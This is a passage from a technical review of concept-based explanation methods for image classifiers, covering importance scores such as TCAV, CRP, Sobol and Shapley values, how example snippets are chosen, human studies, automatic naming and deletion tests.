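The random autoencoders have far higher coverage. In a plane, for example, the directions up, down, left and right form a cone that contains every vector, although none of the four was learned from data. Random vectors spread out in a similar way, while training concentrates the concepts in the directions that pictures produce. High coverage alone therefore does not show that the concepts are meaningful, and Rocchi and colleagues advise reading it together with the other measures.

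The trained autoencoders score higher on $R^2$, as they should. This shows that the discovered concepts contain much of the same information as the human ones, though that information may be spread over many discovered concepts. On individual pictures, the most active discovered concepts agreed only weakly with the most active human ones, and the trained autoencoders in the table scored at most 0.17 out of 1. A user should not expect to find one discovered concept for "beak" and another for "wing".

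Increasing the number of concepts to about twice the number of channels improved $R^2$ and coverage of the human concepts, but further increases brought only small gains and made individual concepts less like the human ones. On a dataset of bird species, the most stable method, an archetypal autoencoder, had a coverage of 0.54 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.73 for the vanilla version and 0.25 for TopK.

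Rocchi and colleagues describe the human concepts as a partial reference, because the list depends on who wrote it and which labels were available. If an autoencoder fails to recover "beak" from a network that has been shown to recognise beaks, its concepts are suspect. A discovered concept with no human counterpart is harder to judge. It may be an artefact of the factorisation or, like the ski pants, a feature that the network uses but nobody thought to list.

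## What does a concept's relevance score mean?

Researchers use "importance" for several quantities. A concept's score can be its share of the logit, the slope of the logit in the concept's direction, its share of the logit's variance, its average contribution across combinations of concepts, or the drop in the logit when the concept is removed. These quantities can rank the same concepts differently, and some of them don't show whether a concept counts for or against the class.

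### One logit, five kinds of score

In the small fur-and-eye network, the fur channel has activation 2 and weight 1.5, and the eye channel has activation 1 and weight 1. The logit for "dog" is therefore 3 + 1 = 4.

CRP divides the logit among concepts. A concept's score is the sum of the relevance that passes through it, $S(c) = \sum_i R_i(c)$. Fur scores 3 and eye scores 1, which are 75% and 25% of the logit.

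TCAV starts from a slope. If $a$ stands for a picture's activations, $v_i$ for a concept vector of length 1 and $g$ for the rest of the network, the slope is

$$\nabla g(a) \cdot v_i = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g(a + \epsilon v_i) - g(a)}{\epsilon}.$$

Here the slopes are the weights, 1.5 and 1. A slope describes how a little more of the concept would change the classifier's output, regardless of how much is already there. In a photo without any fur, the fur channel would still have a slope of 1.5, but its CRP score would be 0.

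The TCAV score itself is the fraction of the class's pictures $X$ in which this slope is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_i = \frac{\big|\{x \in X : \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v_i > 0\}\big|}{|X|}.$$

As Kim and colleagues point out, this score depends only on the slope's sign, so a concept that raises the logit by a tiny amount in every picture scores 1, the maximum. They test whether a concept's score differs significantly from 0.5, so a score of 0.5 means no consistent effect, not medium importance. If only linear steps follow the chosen layer, the slope is the same for every picture, and every concept scores either 0 or 1.

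CRAFT uses the total Sobol index, the share of the logit's variance that involves the concept when the amounts of all concepts vary at random. If the logit is a plain sum of contributions $c_j$, the index is

$$S_i^T = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2},$$

which gives 9/10 for fur and 1/10 for eye.

A removal score, also called occlusion, is the fall in the logit when one concept's amount is set to zero:

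$$\varphi_i = g(uV^{T}) - g(u_{-i}V^{T}).$$

The vector $u$ holds the amount of each concept, $u_{-i}$ is $u$ with concept $i$ set to zero, and the columns of $V$ are the concept vectors. Removing fur lowers the logit by 3, and removing eye lowers it by 1.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who worked together. It averages what a concept adds to every possible combination $S$ of the other concepts. With $m$ concepts and a function $\nu$ that gives the result for each combination, the value is

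$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!} \big[ \nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S) \big].$$

Fur adds 3 whether or not eye is present, so its Shapley value is 3, and eye's is 1.

In the last column of the table, the eye channel's weight changes to −1, which lowers the logit to 3 − 1 = 2. The TCAV rows are based on the assumption that the same weights apply to every picture of the class.

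| Score | Fur and eye, logit 3 + 1 | Fur and eye, logit 3 − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CRP relevance (basic rule) | 3 and 1 | 3 and −1 |
| Slope | 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 and −1 |
| TCAV score | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Removal | 3 and 1 | 3 and −1 |
| Shapley value of the logit | 3 and 1 | 3 and −1 |

CRP, removal and Shapley values agree here because the network is simple. In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues showed that when only a linear step separates the concepts from the logit, removal, slope times amount, and integrated gradients (which adds up slopes along a path) all reduce to the concept's amount times its effect per unit, up to a constant factor. In earlier layers, these scores can differ. Another score, VarGrad, measures how much the slope varies when noise is added to the amounts. With a linear step the slope is constant, so every concept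 scores zero.

### Sign and scale

The negative weight does not change the Sobol indices, which are unsigned. But it makes percentages of the logit awkward, because fur now contributes 150% and eye −50%, which a pie chart cannot show.

A negative score can show that a concept counts against a class. In *CE-FAM* (2025), a method that gives concepts signed contributions, "yellow" has a large negative contribution to the class "indigo bunting", a blue bird, whereas yellow is a trait of the goldfinch. With an unsigned score, yellow would appear as an important concept for indigo buntings, and a reader could easily conclude that it counts in favor of that class.

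Sobol indices square the contributions, so for a plain sum a reader has to take square roots to compare effects. The indices also discard the overall size of the effects. A logit of $0.03M_1 + 0.01M_2$ has the same indices as $3M_1 + M_2$, although the concepts in the first case hardly affect the output.

Slopes have a different problem with scale, because they depend on the length of the concept vector. A factorisation can halve a vector's length and double its amounts without changing the rebuilt activations. For fur, this would raise the amount from 2 to 4 and lower the slope from 1.5 to 0.75, which is below eye's slope of 1. The ranking would reverse even though the network and the picture are the same. Kim and colleagues avoid this by giving every vector length 1. Multiplying slope by amount also avoids it, since 2 × 1.5 and 4 × 0.75 are both 3.

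### When the effect of one concept depends on another

The scores also differ when concepts interact. Suppose one network's logit is 4 if fur and eye are both fully present and 0 if either is missing, as in $4M_1M_2$. In a second network, either concept is enough for the full logit of 4, as in $4(M_1 + M_2 - M_1M_2)$.

| | Removal | Shapley value | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts needed | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 0.57 and 0.57 |
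| Either concept enough | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 0.57 and 0.57 |

When both concepts are needed, removing either one reduces the logit from 4 to 0, so the removal scores add up to 8. When either concept is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Shapley values always add up to the total logit, but they are the same for both networks, and so are the Sobol indices. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to remove the concepts separately and then together.

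The total Sobol indices in the table add up to more than 1 because the sum counts interactions more than once. In the decomposition that Fel and colleagues give in the supplement to the CRAFT paper, each pair's share of the variance counts twice, and each three-way group's counts three times.

For three concepts with the logit $M_1M_2M_3$, the single concepts account for 73% of the variance, the pairs for 24% and the triple for 3%. The total indices are 0.43 each and add up to 1.30. A sum well above 1 therefore indicates interactions, but it doesn't show which concepts interact.

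Interactions between concepts can also completely hide a concept's effect from its score. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a model whose output is the exclusive-or of its concepts. With two concepts, one of them fur, the output is 1 if exactly one is present. In half of the pictures with output 1, more fur would raise the output, and in the other half it would lower it. Fur's TCAV score would be about 0.5, which indicates no consistent effect, even though the output can't be determined without knowing whether fur is present.

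Scores that account for interactions between concepts take more computation. An exact Shapley value for 25 concepts needs the result for all $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, combinations of them, so software usually approximates it. With CRAFT's default of 32 pairs of masks, Sobol indices take 864 runs per picture for 25 concepts, but about 123,000 for a sparse autoencoder with 3,840. *FaCT* (2025) warns that some scores designed for a few concepts per class may be hard to scale to large sets shared by all classes, and that a fair comparison of scores must use the same concepts from the same layer.

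### ConceptSHAP and the recovery of accuracy

ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses the Shapley formula, but it divides up accuracy instead of the logit. Its $\nu$ is the completeness score of a set of concepts:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts alone} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}.$$

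If the full model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time and the concepts alone give 80% accuracy, the completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75. To measure the accuracy from the concepts, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to turn the concept amounts back into activations, then run the rest of the original model on those activations. In the exclusive-or example with two concepts, completeness is 0 with either concept alone and 1 with both, so each gets a ConceptSHAP score of 0.5.

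A concept can have a large effect on the output and still receive a modest ConceptSHAP score. Yeh and colleagues found this with a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One of its concepts covered direct criticism, such as "worst" and "awful", and another covered milder negative wording, such as "not" and "doesn't". To measure the effects, they added five typical passages for one concept to the end of every test review. Before this change, the average prediction was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

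| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding passages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct criticism | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| Milder negative wording | 0.306 | 0.364 |

Direct criticism lowered the prediction far more, but the milder concept has the higher score. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the milder concept helps with weakly negative sentences that direct criticism explains poorly. This is plausible, because a review full of words like "awful" is already easy to classify, so there is little accuracy left to gain. Both concepts count towards a negative review, but their scores are positive because each helps to recover the right answer.

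ConceptSHAP can also be computed for one class, using only that class's pictures. But *LIBERTy* (2026) points out that both ConceptSHAP and TCAV mainly describe a model's behaviour across a dataset, so neither is suited to explaining a single photo.

### The same concept in different classes

A concept is important only relative to a particular class. In Achtibat and colleagues' study of button channels, the round-button channels counted for "remote control" and against "laptop", while the keyboard channel did the reverse. Yet in the photo of a remote control, all four channels were active along the same diagonal strip, so they looked interchangeable from their activations alone. The fourth channel, 446, might seem useless from its scores for these two classes, but it is highly relevant for typewriter keyboards.

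One channel can also help several classes for unrelated reasons. In another layer, channel 361 contributes to "safe" and "whistle" by detecting the fine white lettering of watermarks on the photos. It contributes to "puma" by detecting whiskers and to "spiderweb" by detecting the web.

Even a correct score for the predicted class may not explain why the network predicted that class rather than another, because the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Suppose a concept adds 3 to the logit for "beagle" and 4 to the logit for "English foxhound", a similar breed. The concept is strong evidence for "beagle", but it moves the decision towards "English foxhound".

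Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, therefore score the difference between two logits, $M = z_{\text{beagle}} - z_{\text{foxhound}}$. They take concepts from CRAFT's factorisation and replace the Sobol index with integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = u_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(\alpha u)}{\partial u_i} \, d\alpha.$$

The calculation starts with all the concept amounts at zero, increases them together to their values in the picture, and adds up the effect of concept $i$ along the way. A positive score favours the beagle and a negative one the foxhound. The concept in the example scores 3 − 4 = −1.

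Visser and colleagues studied a ResNet50 that often confuses beagles with foxhounds. They extracted ten concepts from beagle pictures and scored how much each one favoured "beagle" over "foxhound". One had a strongly negative score, so it favoured the foxhound. Another was important for "beagle" in general but mattered much less for this choice. Several concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled out. More of the same concepts clearly favoured the beagle when the alternative was "Rhodesian ridgeback", which may help explain why the network confuses those two breeds less often.

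Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of these scores because the factorisation loses part of the activations. They are more confident in the ranking and signs.

### From single pictures to a whole class

A concept's global score depends on how its local scores are combined. If a concept scores +2 in half of the pictures and −2 in the other half, the average is 0, even though the concept has a strong effect in every picture. The average of the absolute values is 2, which shows the strength of the effect but not its change of direction. Visser and colleagues define both averages, which are more informative together.

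*PiCo* (2026), a method for large models of geographic data, averages the absolute Shapley values $\psi_{i,k}$ of each concept $k$ over all $N$ samples and then divides by the total for the class:

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\psi_{i,k}|}{\sum_{l} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\psi_{i,l}|}.$$

The scores for each class add up to 1, which removes both the sign and the size of the effects. Average values of 3 and 1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and so do 0.03 and 0.01. The Shapley values in *PiCo* also describe a second classifier trained on the concepts alone, so they show what the concepts can predict and only indirectly what the original model does with them.

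In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues keep two aspects of a concept's role in a class apart. For every picture $x$, they find the concept with the highest local score $\varphi_j(x)$. A concept's prevalence is how often it comes first, and its reliability is how often the network is right when it does:

$$\text{prevalence}(i) = P\big(\arg\max_j \varphi_j(x) = i\big),$$

$$\text{reliability}(i) = P\big(\text{correct} \mid \arg\max_j \varphi_j(x) = i\big).$$

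For the class "lemon", the researchers display four concepts, which they describe as peel texture, the shape of a lemon wedge, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round, yellow objects. Peel texture came first in 90% of the pictures. When the pile came first, the network's accuracy was only 40%.

In a set of 1,000 pictures, the peel would rank first in 900, and one of the other three concepts would rank first in each of the remaining 100. A single average over the class would mostly reflect the peel and would barely show the low reliability on pictures where the pile concept ranks first. Those pictures may be harder to classify, for example because the fruit is too small for the peel to be visible, so the low reliability does not mean that the pile concept lowers the lemon logit.

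A prevalent concept can also cause errors. The network classified an orange as a lemon because of its similar peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape. In both cases the concept was present and raised the lemon logit, so the explanation gives the actual reason for the mistake.

Prevalence depends only on which concept ranks first in each picture, so it can miss a concept that consistently ranks second. If three concepts score 3, 2 and 0 in one picture and 0, 2 and 3 in another, the middle concept has the highest average, 2 against 1.5 for each of the others, but its prevalence is zero.

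### Reading a bar chart of concept scores

Most concept methods present their scores as a bar chart, and what a reader can conclude from it depends on the formula for the scores. Suppose that in CRAFT's chart for "chain saw" the bar for jeans is twice as long as the bar for the tree trunk. The reader can conclude that changes in the amount of jeans account for more of the variation in the chain saw logit than changes in the amount of tree trunk, at least when the network runs on the rebuilt activations. If the concepts do not interact, the effect of jeans is about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as large as that of the trunk.

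The chart does not show that jeans raise the logit or that most chain saw photos contain them. It also does not show that the network would stop predicting "chain saw" without them, because the remaining concepts may be enough to keep that class ranked first. It gives no information about jeans in other classes or about any one photo.

In a CRP chart for one photo, bars of 3 for fur and 1 for eye mean that the chosen rules assigned three times as much of the logit to fur as to eye. Removing the fur need not lower the logit by 3, since later layers may respond differently once it is gone. These charts usually show only the top few channels, so the reader also needs to know how much of the logit those channels cover. Five channels that together hold 10% of the logit explain little of it, even if their bars differ greatly in length.

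The length of a bar also depends on how finely the method divides the concepts. If it splits fur into four similar concepts that contribute 0.75 each, and eye contributes 1, eye will be at the top of the chart even though fur contributes three times as much in total. Before concluding that a feature matters little, a reader should look for other bars whose snippets show the same feature and, if the scores are additive, add them up.

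## Do the example snippets show what a concept is?

Example snippets usually show something that a concept responds to, but rarely everything, and viewers have to guess which property of the snippets matters. A score labelled "fur" is misleading if the channel behind it also responds to grass. How the software chooses, crops and masks the snippets also affects what people see in them.

### Choosing the pictures

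Activation maximisation ranks every picture in a dataset by how strongly it activates a channel, and displays the first few. The software has to combine the activations $a_i(x)$ of the channel's units into one number. It can add them up or take the largest:

$$T^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x), \qquad T^{\text{act}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i a_i(x).$$

Achtibat and colleagues introduced relevance maximisation together with CRP. It ranks pictures by the channel's relevance instead:

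$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid y), \qquad T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid y).$$

Here $R_i(x \mid y)$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in picture $x$ when the backward pass starts from class $y$. The user can choose the true class, the predicted class or any other, so one channel can have a separate set of snippets for each class. For example, one channel in VGG-16 contributed most to "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". The snippets for these classes showed berries, stripes and the fleshy growths on a hen's head, all red.

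For each concept, CRAFT displays the crops with the largest coefficients in its factorisation, whether or not the concept affects the class. The crop with the largest coefficient may not be the purest example. If the concept vectors are (2, 1, 0) for blade and (0, 1, 2) for trunk, a crop with activations (6, 6, 6) contains three units of each concept. A crop that shows only a blade and has activations (4, 2, 0) contains two units of blade. CRAFT would therefore rank the mixed crop above the blade-only crop for "blade".

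### When activation and relevance select different pictures

A channel can be highly active in a picture without contributing to the prediction. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0, a_1 - a_2)$ from the activations of two channels. In photo A the activations are 6 and 7, so the unit outputs 0 and passes no relevance back. In photo B they are 3 and 1, so the unit outputs 2. If the unit's relevance is also 2, channel 1 receives 3 and channel 2 receives −1. Activation maximisation would choose photo A to illustrate channel 1, even though the channel receives no relevance from this unit there, while relevance maximisation would choose photo B.

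Achtibat and colleagues found large differences of this kind in real networks.

| Channel | Top pictures by activation | Top pictures by relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 350, in VGG-16 | brightly coloured cars, bananas, artichokes | alligators, crocodiles, limousines |
| 361, in another version of VGG-16 | thin white lines, as in spiderwebs and whiskers | white lettering |
| 55, in the first layer of a ResNet34 for birds | green | yellow |

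For channel 350, eight of the ten classes with the strongest average activation were vehicles. But in the picture with the highest activation, an ambulance, the channel ranked only 27th in its layer, with 0.8% of the total absolute relevance. In the picture with the highest relevance, an alligator, it ranked second with 5.1%. The network seems to use this channel largely for the coarse texture of reptile skin, which would be hard to guess from the colourful cars alone.

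The weights of channel 55 explain its two sets of pictures. Green light activates the filter strongly, blue suppresses it, and red makes little difference. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so the filter responds to yellow too, but pure green gives the highest activation. The network uses the channel to detect yellow feathers.

The choice between the sum and the maximum also affects which pictures are selected. For a channel that was mostly relevant in pictures of the sea, the maximum activation selected dogs' legs with long fur. For a channel that detected ties, the sum of activations selected round, orange objects. Water covers much of a picture and a tie only a small part, so the sum works better for water and the maximum for ties, but the analyst does not know the size of the feature in advance. Relevance maximisation gave similar pictures with either formula, which makes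 it more stable, but stability alone does not show that the pictures are the right ones.

Even when both methods used the sum, their sets shared less than 30% of their pictures on average. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both sets. Relevance-based snippets show how the network uses the channel on familiar pictures, but they depend on the propagation rules and leave out inputs that activate the channel without affecting the result. Those inputs could still matter in an unusual photo, where the other channels behave differently.

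### Cropping and masking

A whole picture contains many things besides the concept, so the software first crops it to the receptive field of the most active or most relevant unit, which is the part of the picture that can influence that unit. In deep layers this field may cover the entire picture, so cropping alone is often not enough.

Achtibat and colleagues then compute a CRP heatmap for the channel within the crop, smooth it, and black out the parts of the crop where it falls below 40% of its maximum. In one set of examples, the full pictures included a bird with a striking red dot on its head and a drilling machine with a blue spark. Cropping and masking showed that the channel responded to the stripes on the bird's breast and to hair-like sparks elsewhere in the drilling picture. The researchers admit that the full pictures had misled them too.

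Masking is risky because it relies on the heatmap, whose fine detail may have little to do with the channel, as the objection to the $z^+$-rule showed. A high threshold can also remove context that the channel needs. For example, if a channel responds to an animal only when there is a branch beneath it, masking the branch makes the channel look like a general animal detector. Comparing the masked snippet with the full crop helps catch such mistakes.

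### Can people recognise what the snippets share?

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT's snippets on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople, all unpaid volunteers. In the intruder task, participants saw five crops from one class, four from the same concept and one from a different concept, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. The researchers repeated the task with sub-concepts, which CRAFT obtains by splitting a concept at an earlier layer.

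In the cluster-choice task, participants saw a crop and two groups of crops, one for the sub-concept and one for the larger concept containing it. They chose the group that the crop fit better, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Intruder found, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Sub-concept group preferred | 76.1% | 75.0% |

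Laypeople and experts both found the intruder far more often than chance, so the snippets of a concept tend to look alike. The gain from splitting was significant only for laypeople (p = 0.043, against 0.18 for experts). The preference for the sub-concept group was significant for both, but this is less surprising because the crop belonged to the sub-concept, and a smaller group of similar crops would often suit it better, however the software had formed the group. A comparison with groups based only on visual similarity would show how much CRAFT contributes.

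Crops that look alike also don't necessarily show what the model uses. When the network had random weights, CRAFT grouped crops mainly by colour. People could probably find a brown intruder among green crops, even though such a network has learned nothing about the class.

Elisha and colleagues tested whether people could match example snippets to a new image. The 58 participants saw a test image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates for the same class, each illustrated by typical examples. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants also said whether they could recognise the concepts and described them in words.

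| | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Similarity of descriptions of the same concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72% | 70% | 0.52 |
| ACE | 58% | 50% | 0.41 |
| MCD | 34% | 62% | 0.47 |

People recognised MCD's concepts at least as often as ACE's (the difference was not significant) but matched them to new pictures much less often. A viewer can therefore feel sure of what a concept is and still fail to identify it in another picture. ConEx had an advantage in this task because its concepts come from a language model's list of features that people can name. The test covered five ImageNet classes and measured how clear the concepts were to people, not whether the classifier relied on them.

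### What the top few snippets leave out

A channel's top snippets show only what activates it most strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that most earlier studies with human participants tested only whether a description fitted the top images. Those studies did not test whether the description also fits images with lower activations, or whether everything that fits the description activates the unit.

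Suppose a dataset has six pictures. A channel has activation 4 for two Dalmatians, 3 for two other dogs, and 0 for a cat and a car. The top two pictures fit the names "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" equally well. To choose between the names, Oikarinen and colleagues use the correlation between the activations $a_i$ and labels $c_i$, which are 1 if picture $i$ fits the name and 0 if it does not:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}.$$

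The symbols $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stand for the means and standard deviations over all $n$ pictures.

| Name | Fits the top two pictures | Correlation over all six |
|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | yes | 0.69 |
| dog | yes | 0.97 |
| animal | yes | 0.61 |

The correlation shows that "Dalmatian" is too narrow, because the channel also responds to other dogs, and that "animal" is too broad, because the channel does not respond to the cat.

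Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people check every picture in a dataset for one name for one unit would cost about $600. Their raters were also wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 pictures contain a concept, raters with this error rate would correctly mark 87 of them but also wrongly mark 1,287 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore show raters mainly the most informative pictures, correct for this selection, and allow for rater errors when combining the answers. This reduced the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

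An analyst without such a budget can still show pictures from the middle of the activation range next to the top ones. In the example, these would include the other dogs.

Snippets can also only show what the dataset's pictures contain. When Achtibat and colleagues took snippets for their bird classifier from bird photos alone, the pictures were often filled by whole birds that shared several features. Adding ImageNet photos showed the same patterns on other objects, which made it easier to identify one channel as "dots" and another as "red spot". These photos helped even though the classifier never trained on them, but unfamiliar pictures may also activate a channel in ways that do not occur in normal use.

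### Channels with several meanings

When a channel responds to several unrelated things, its top snippets may show only one of them. If the snippets show them all, the viewer may look for a common feature that does not exist.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, propose a way to split such a unit into several "virtual" ones. They assume that each meaning reaches the unit through a different group of lower-layer units. For each of the 100 pictures that activate unit $k$ most strongly, they compute the contribution of every unit $i$ in the layer below:

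$$R_i = A_i \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i},$$

where $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the activations of the two units. K-means then groups the pictures by these contributions, and each group becomes a virtual unit with its own snippets.

For example, a unit might add up the activations of a "fur" unit and a "straight edges" unit. A photo of a hairy dog could have contributions of 4 from fur and 0.5 from edges, and a picture of a maze could have 0.2 from fur and 4 from edges. The unit's activation is similar for both pictures, at 4.5 and 4.2, but the contributions separate them. PURE split one real unit into "hairy dog" and "maze", and another into "lipstick" and "boar".

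An earlier method grouped the pictures by activations instead of contributions, but activations also reflect everything else in the picture. For example, one unit responded to vegetation on the horizon, and its top pictures also contained planes or boats. Grouping by activations exaggerated the differences between these pictures, although the unit responded to the same feature in all of them.

Once the groups exist, an analyst can compute the contributions for a new photo and assign it to the closest group. This would be useful with CRP because the user could then see the snippets for the meaning that applies to that photo.

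Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to measure how similar the snippets within each group were. PURE's groups were more distinct than those of the activation-based method, and almost as distinct as groups formed directly from the appearance of the snippets. The evaluation involved no people, and the researchers acknowledge that they treated CLIP's similarities as an ideal measure of what people can understand. The analyst also has to set the number of groups, which was two in most of the experiments. With that setting, k-means splits even a unit with a single meaning into two groups, so the analyst should first check whether the groups really differ.

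CRAFT's concept vectors can avoid some of these mixtures, but they do not always separate features that usually occur together, such as a rabbit's fur and the grass beneath it.

### Synthesised images

Instead of choosing a picture from a dataset, software can create one that activates the unit as strongly as possible. It usually starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation:

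$$x^{*} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{x} \; a(x).$$

The synthesised image $x^{*}$ can show a pattern alone even if no photo in the dataset does. This helps when two features always appear together in the photos, because $x^{*}$ only has to contain the one that activates the unit. Fel and colleagues show such images for CRAFT's concept vectors next to the crops.

Without further constraints, an image synthesised to activate a unit may be a noise-like pattern that means nothing to a person. Constraints that favour natural-looking images reduce this problem, but Achtibat and colleagues cite user studies in which people found synthesised images more abstract and harder to interpret than real examples. If a unit has several meanings, a single synthesised image either mixes them into something unrecognisable or shows only one of them.

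Synthesised images can expose a deliberately misleading set of snippets, but not reliably. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, altered a network so that unrelated pictures replaced the top images of its channels. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, and the synthesised images for the same channels stayed largely unchanged. However, *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) showed that synthesised images can also be made to mislead while the model keeps most of its accuracy. Agreement between real and synthesised examples is therefore reassuring to someone checking an outside supplier's model only if the supplier had no reason to hide anything.

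### Names from a vision-language model

A large network has thousands of units, too many for a person to name by looking at snippets. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate this step with a CLIP-type model, which turns both pictures and text into vectors and gives matching pictures and text similar ones. For each unit $k$, SemanticLens collects a set $\mathcal{E}_k$ of about 30 cropped pictures with high activation and averages their vectors:

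$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} F(x),$$

where $F$ is the CLIP-type model. It then compares this average with the vectors for a list of possible names. The unit gets the name with the highest cosine similarity, provided that the name fits better than an empty text does.

With this, users can also search for a concept they suspect the model has learned, instead of going through snippets one by one. In a ResNet50v2, a search for "person" found a unit for hijabs and another for dark skin, and the software gave dog-related names to more than a hundred units.

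The automatic step takes its names from a list written beforehand, so a concept missing from the list gets no name or a poor one. Several units that contributed to the class "ox" matched nothing on the list. When the researchers looked at the snippets themselves, they found palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, who often appear in the photos ploughing with oxen. A developer would want to know about these background features.

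A unit with several meanings also tends to match every name badly. If the vectors for "dog" and "maze" are perpendicular, and half of the snippets show dogs and half show mazes, the average vector lies midway between the two and has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to each. A broader name that fits neither group well could then have the highest similarity.

SemanticLens can flag such cases without naming them. Its clarity score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of snippets. Its polysemanticity score divides the snippets into two clusters and subtracts the similarity between the clusters from 1. For example, with two identical dog vectors and two identical maze vectors, two of the six pairs have similarity 1 and the other four have similarity 0, so clarity is 0.33. Polysemanticity is 1, the value for two unrelated clusters. A person can use these scores to decide which units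 to inspect first.

Similarity in CLIP's vectors need not match similarity in the classifier. Dreyer and colleagues note that the stripes of a zebra and those of a striped boarfish may look like the same concept, but a model that has to tell the two animals apart may treat them very differently. The name also depends entirely on the chosen snippets. If the top snippets show green but the network uses the channel for yellow, the software will name the wrong colour.

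Other naming methods use generative language models, which can write their own descriptions instead of choosing from a list. Most of these methods also start with the top images. MAIA, an agent built on a language model, can also test a guess by generating or editing images and observing how the unit responds.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared popular naming methods on two vision models, scoring them by correlation over the whole range of activations. Recent methods based on language models did worse than a simpler one, Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted mixture of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Unlike a single name for the top snippets, such a description can include several meanings and indicate how strongly the unit responds to each.

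## Do the scores reflect what the model computes?

Researchers test concept scores mainly by removing concepts and recording how the model's output changes, or by trying to calculate the output from the explanation alone. CRAFT's scores do well in removal tests, but its explanations scored almost as poorly as random ones in a 2026 benchmark of the second kind. Much of that poor result probably comes from how the benchmark used CRAFT's scores. CRP's concept scores seem to have had little independent testing.

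### Removing and restoring concepts

A deletion test sets the concept amounts to zero one after another, starting with the highest-scored concept, and runs the rest of the network after each step. If the scores are right, the logit falls quickly. An insertion test starts with every amount at zero and restores the concepts in the same order, so the logit should rise quickly. The area under the curve of logits summarizes each test in one number.

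Suppose that a photo's logit for "dog" is 4, with contributions of 3 from fur, 1 from eye and 0 from grass. A good ranking and a bad one give these deletion results:

| Order of removal | Logit at the start | After one removal | After two | After three | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur, eye, grass | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| grass, eye, fur | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A lower area under the curve is better for deletion, and a higher one is better for insertion. Some papers reverse the deletion scale. Bhusal and colleagues give CRAFT a deletion score of 0.752 on ImageNet with ResNet-34, but they count higher values as better, so readers cannot compare that score with an area under the curve.

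In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues used these tests to compare the Sobol ranking with the TCAV ranking. They ran 100,000 random ImageNet pictures through a ResNet50V2 and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With the Sobol ranking, the logit fell faster in the deletion test and rose faster in the insertion test. The same happened when they replaced NMF with PCA or two other factorisations.

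The Sobol and TCAV rankings used the same concepts, so the difference in results must come from the scores. But TCAV is a weak baseline, because its score ignores how steeply the logit changes along a concept. The experiment provides no evidence that Sobol indices are better than a simpler score, such as the fall in the logit when one concept is removed.

### Why several scores tie in the second-to-last layer

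In 2023, Fel and colleagues proved that four simple scores get the best possible result on these tests when the concepts come from the second-to-last layer. The four are removal, slope times amount, integrated gradients, and RISE, which averages the output over many random masks.

The reason is that only a linear step follows this layer. The logit is then a plain sum,

$$y = \sum_i c_i + b, \qquad c_i = u_i \, (v_i \cdot w),$$

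where $u_i$ is the amount of concept $i$, $v_i$ its concept vector, $w$ the class weights and $b$ a constant. Removing a set of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions $c_i$. To lower it as much as possible with any given number of removals, one removes the largest contributions first. A score $\varphi$ is therefore optimal if it puts the concepts in the same order:

$$c_i \ge c_j \;\Longrightarrow\; \varphi_i \ge \varphi_j.$$

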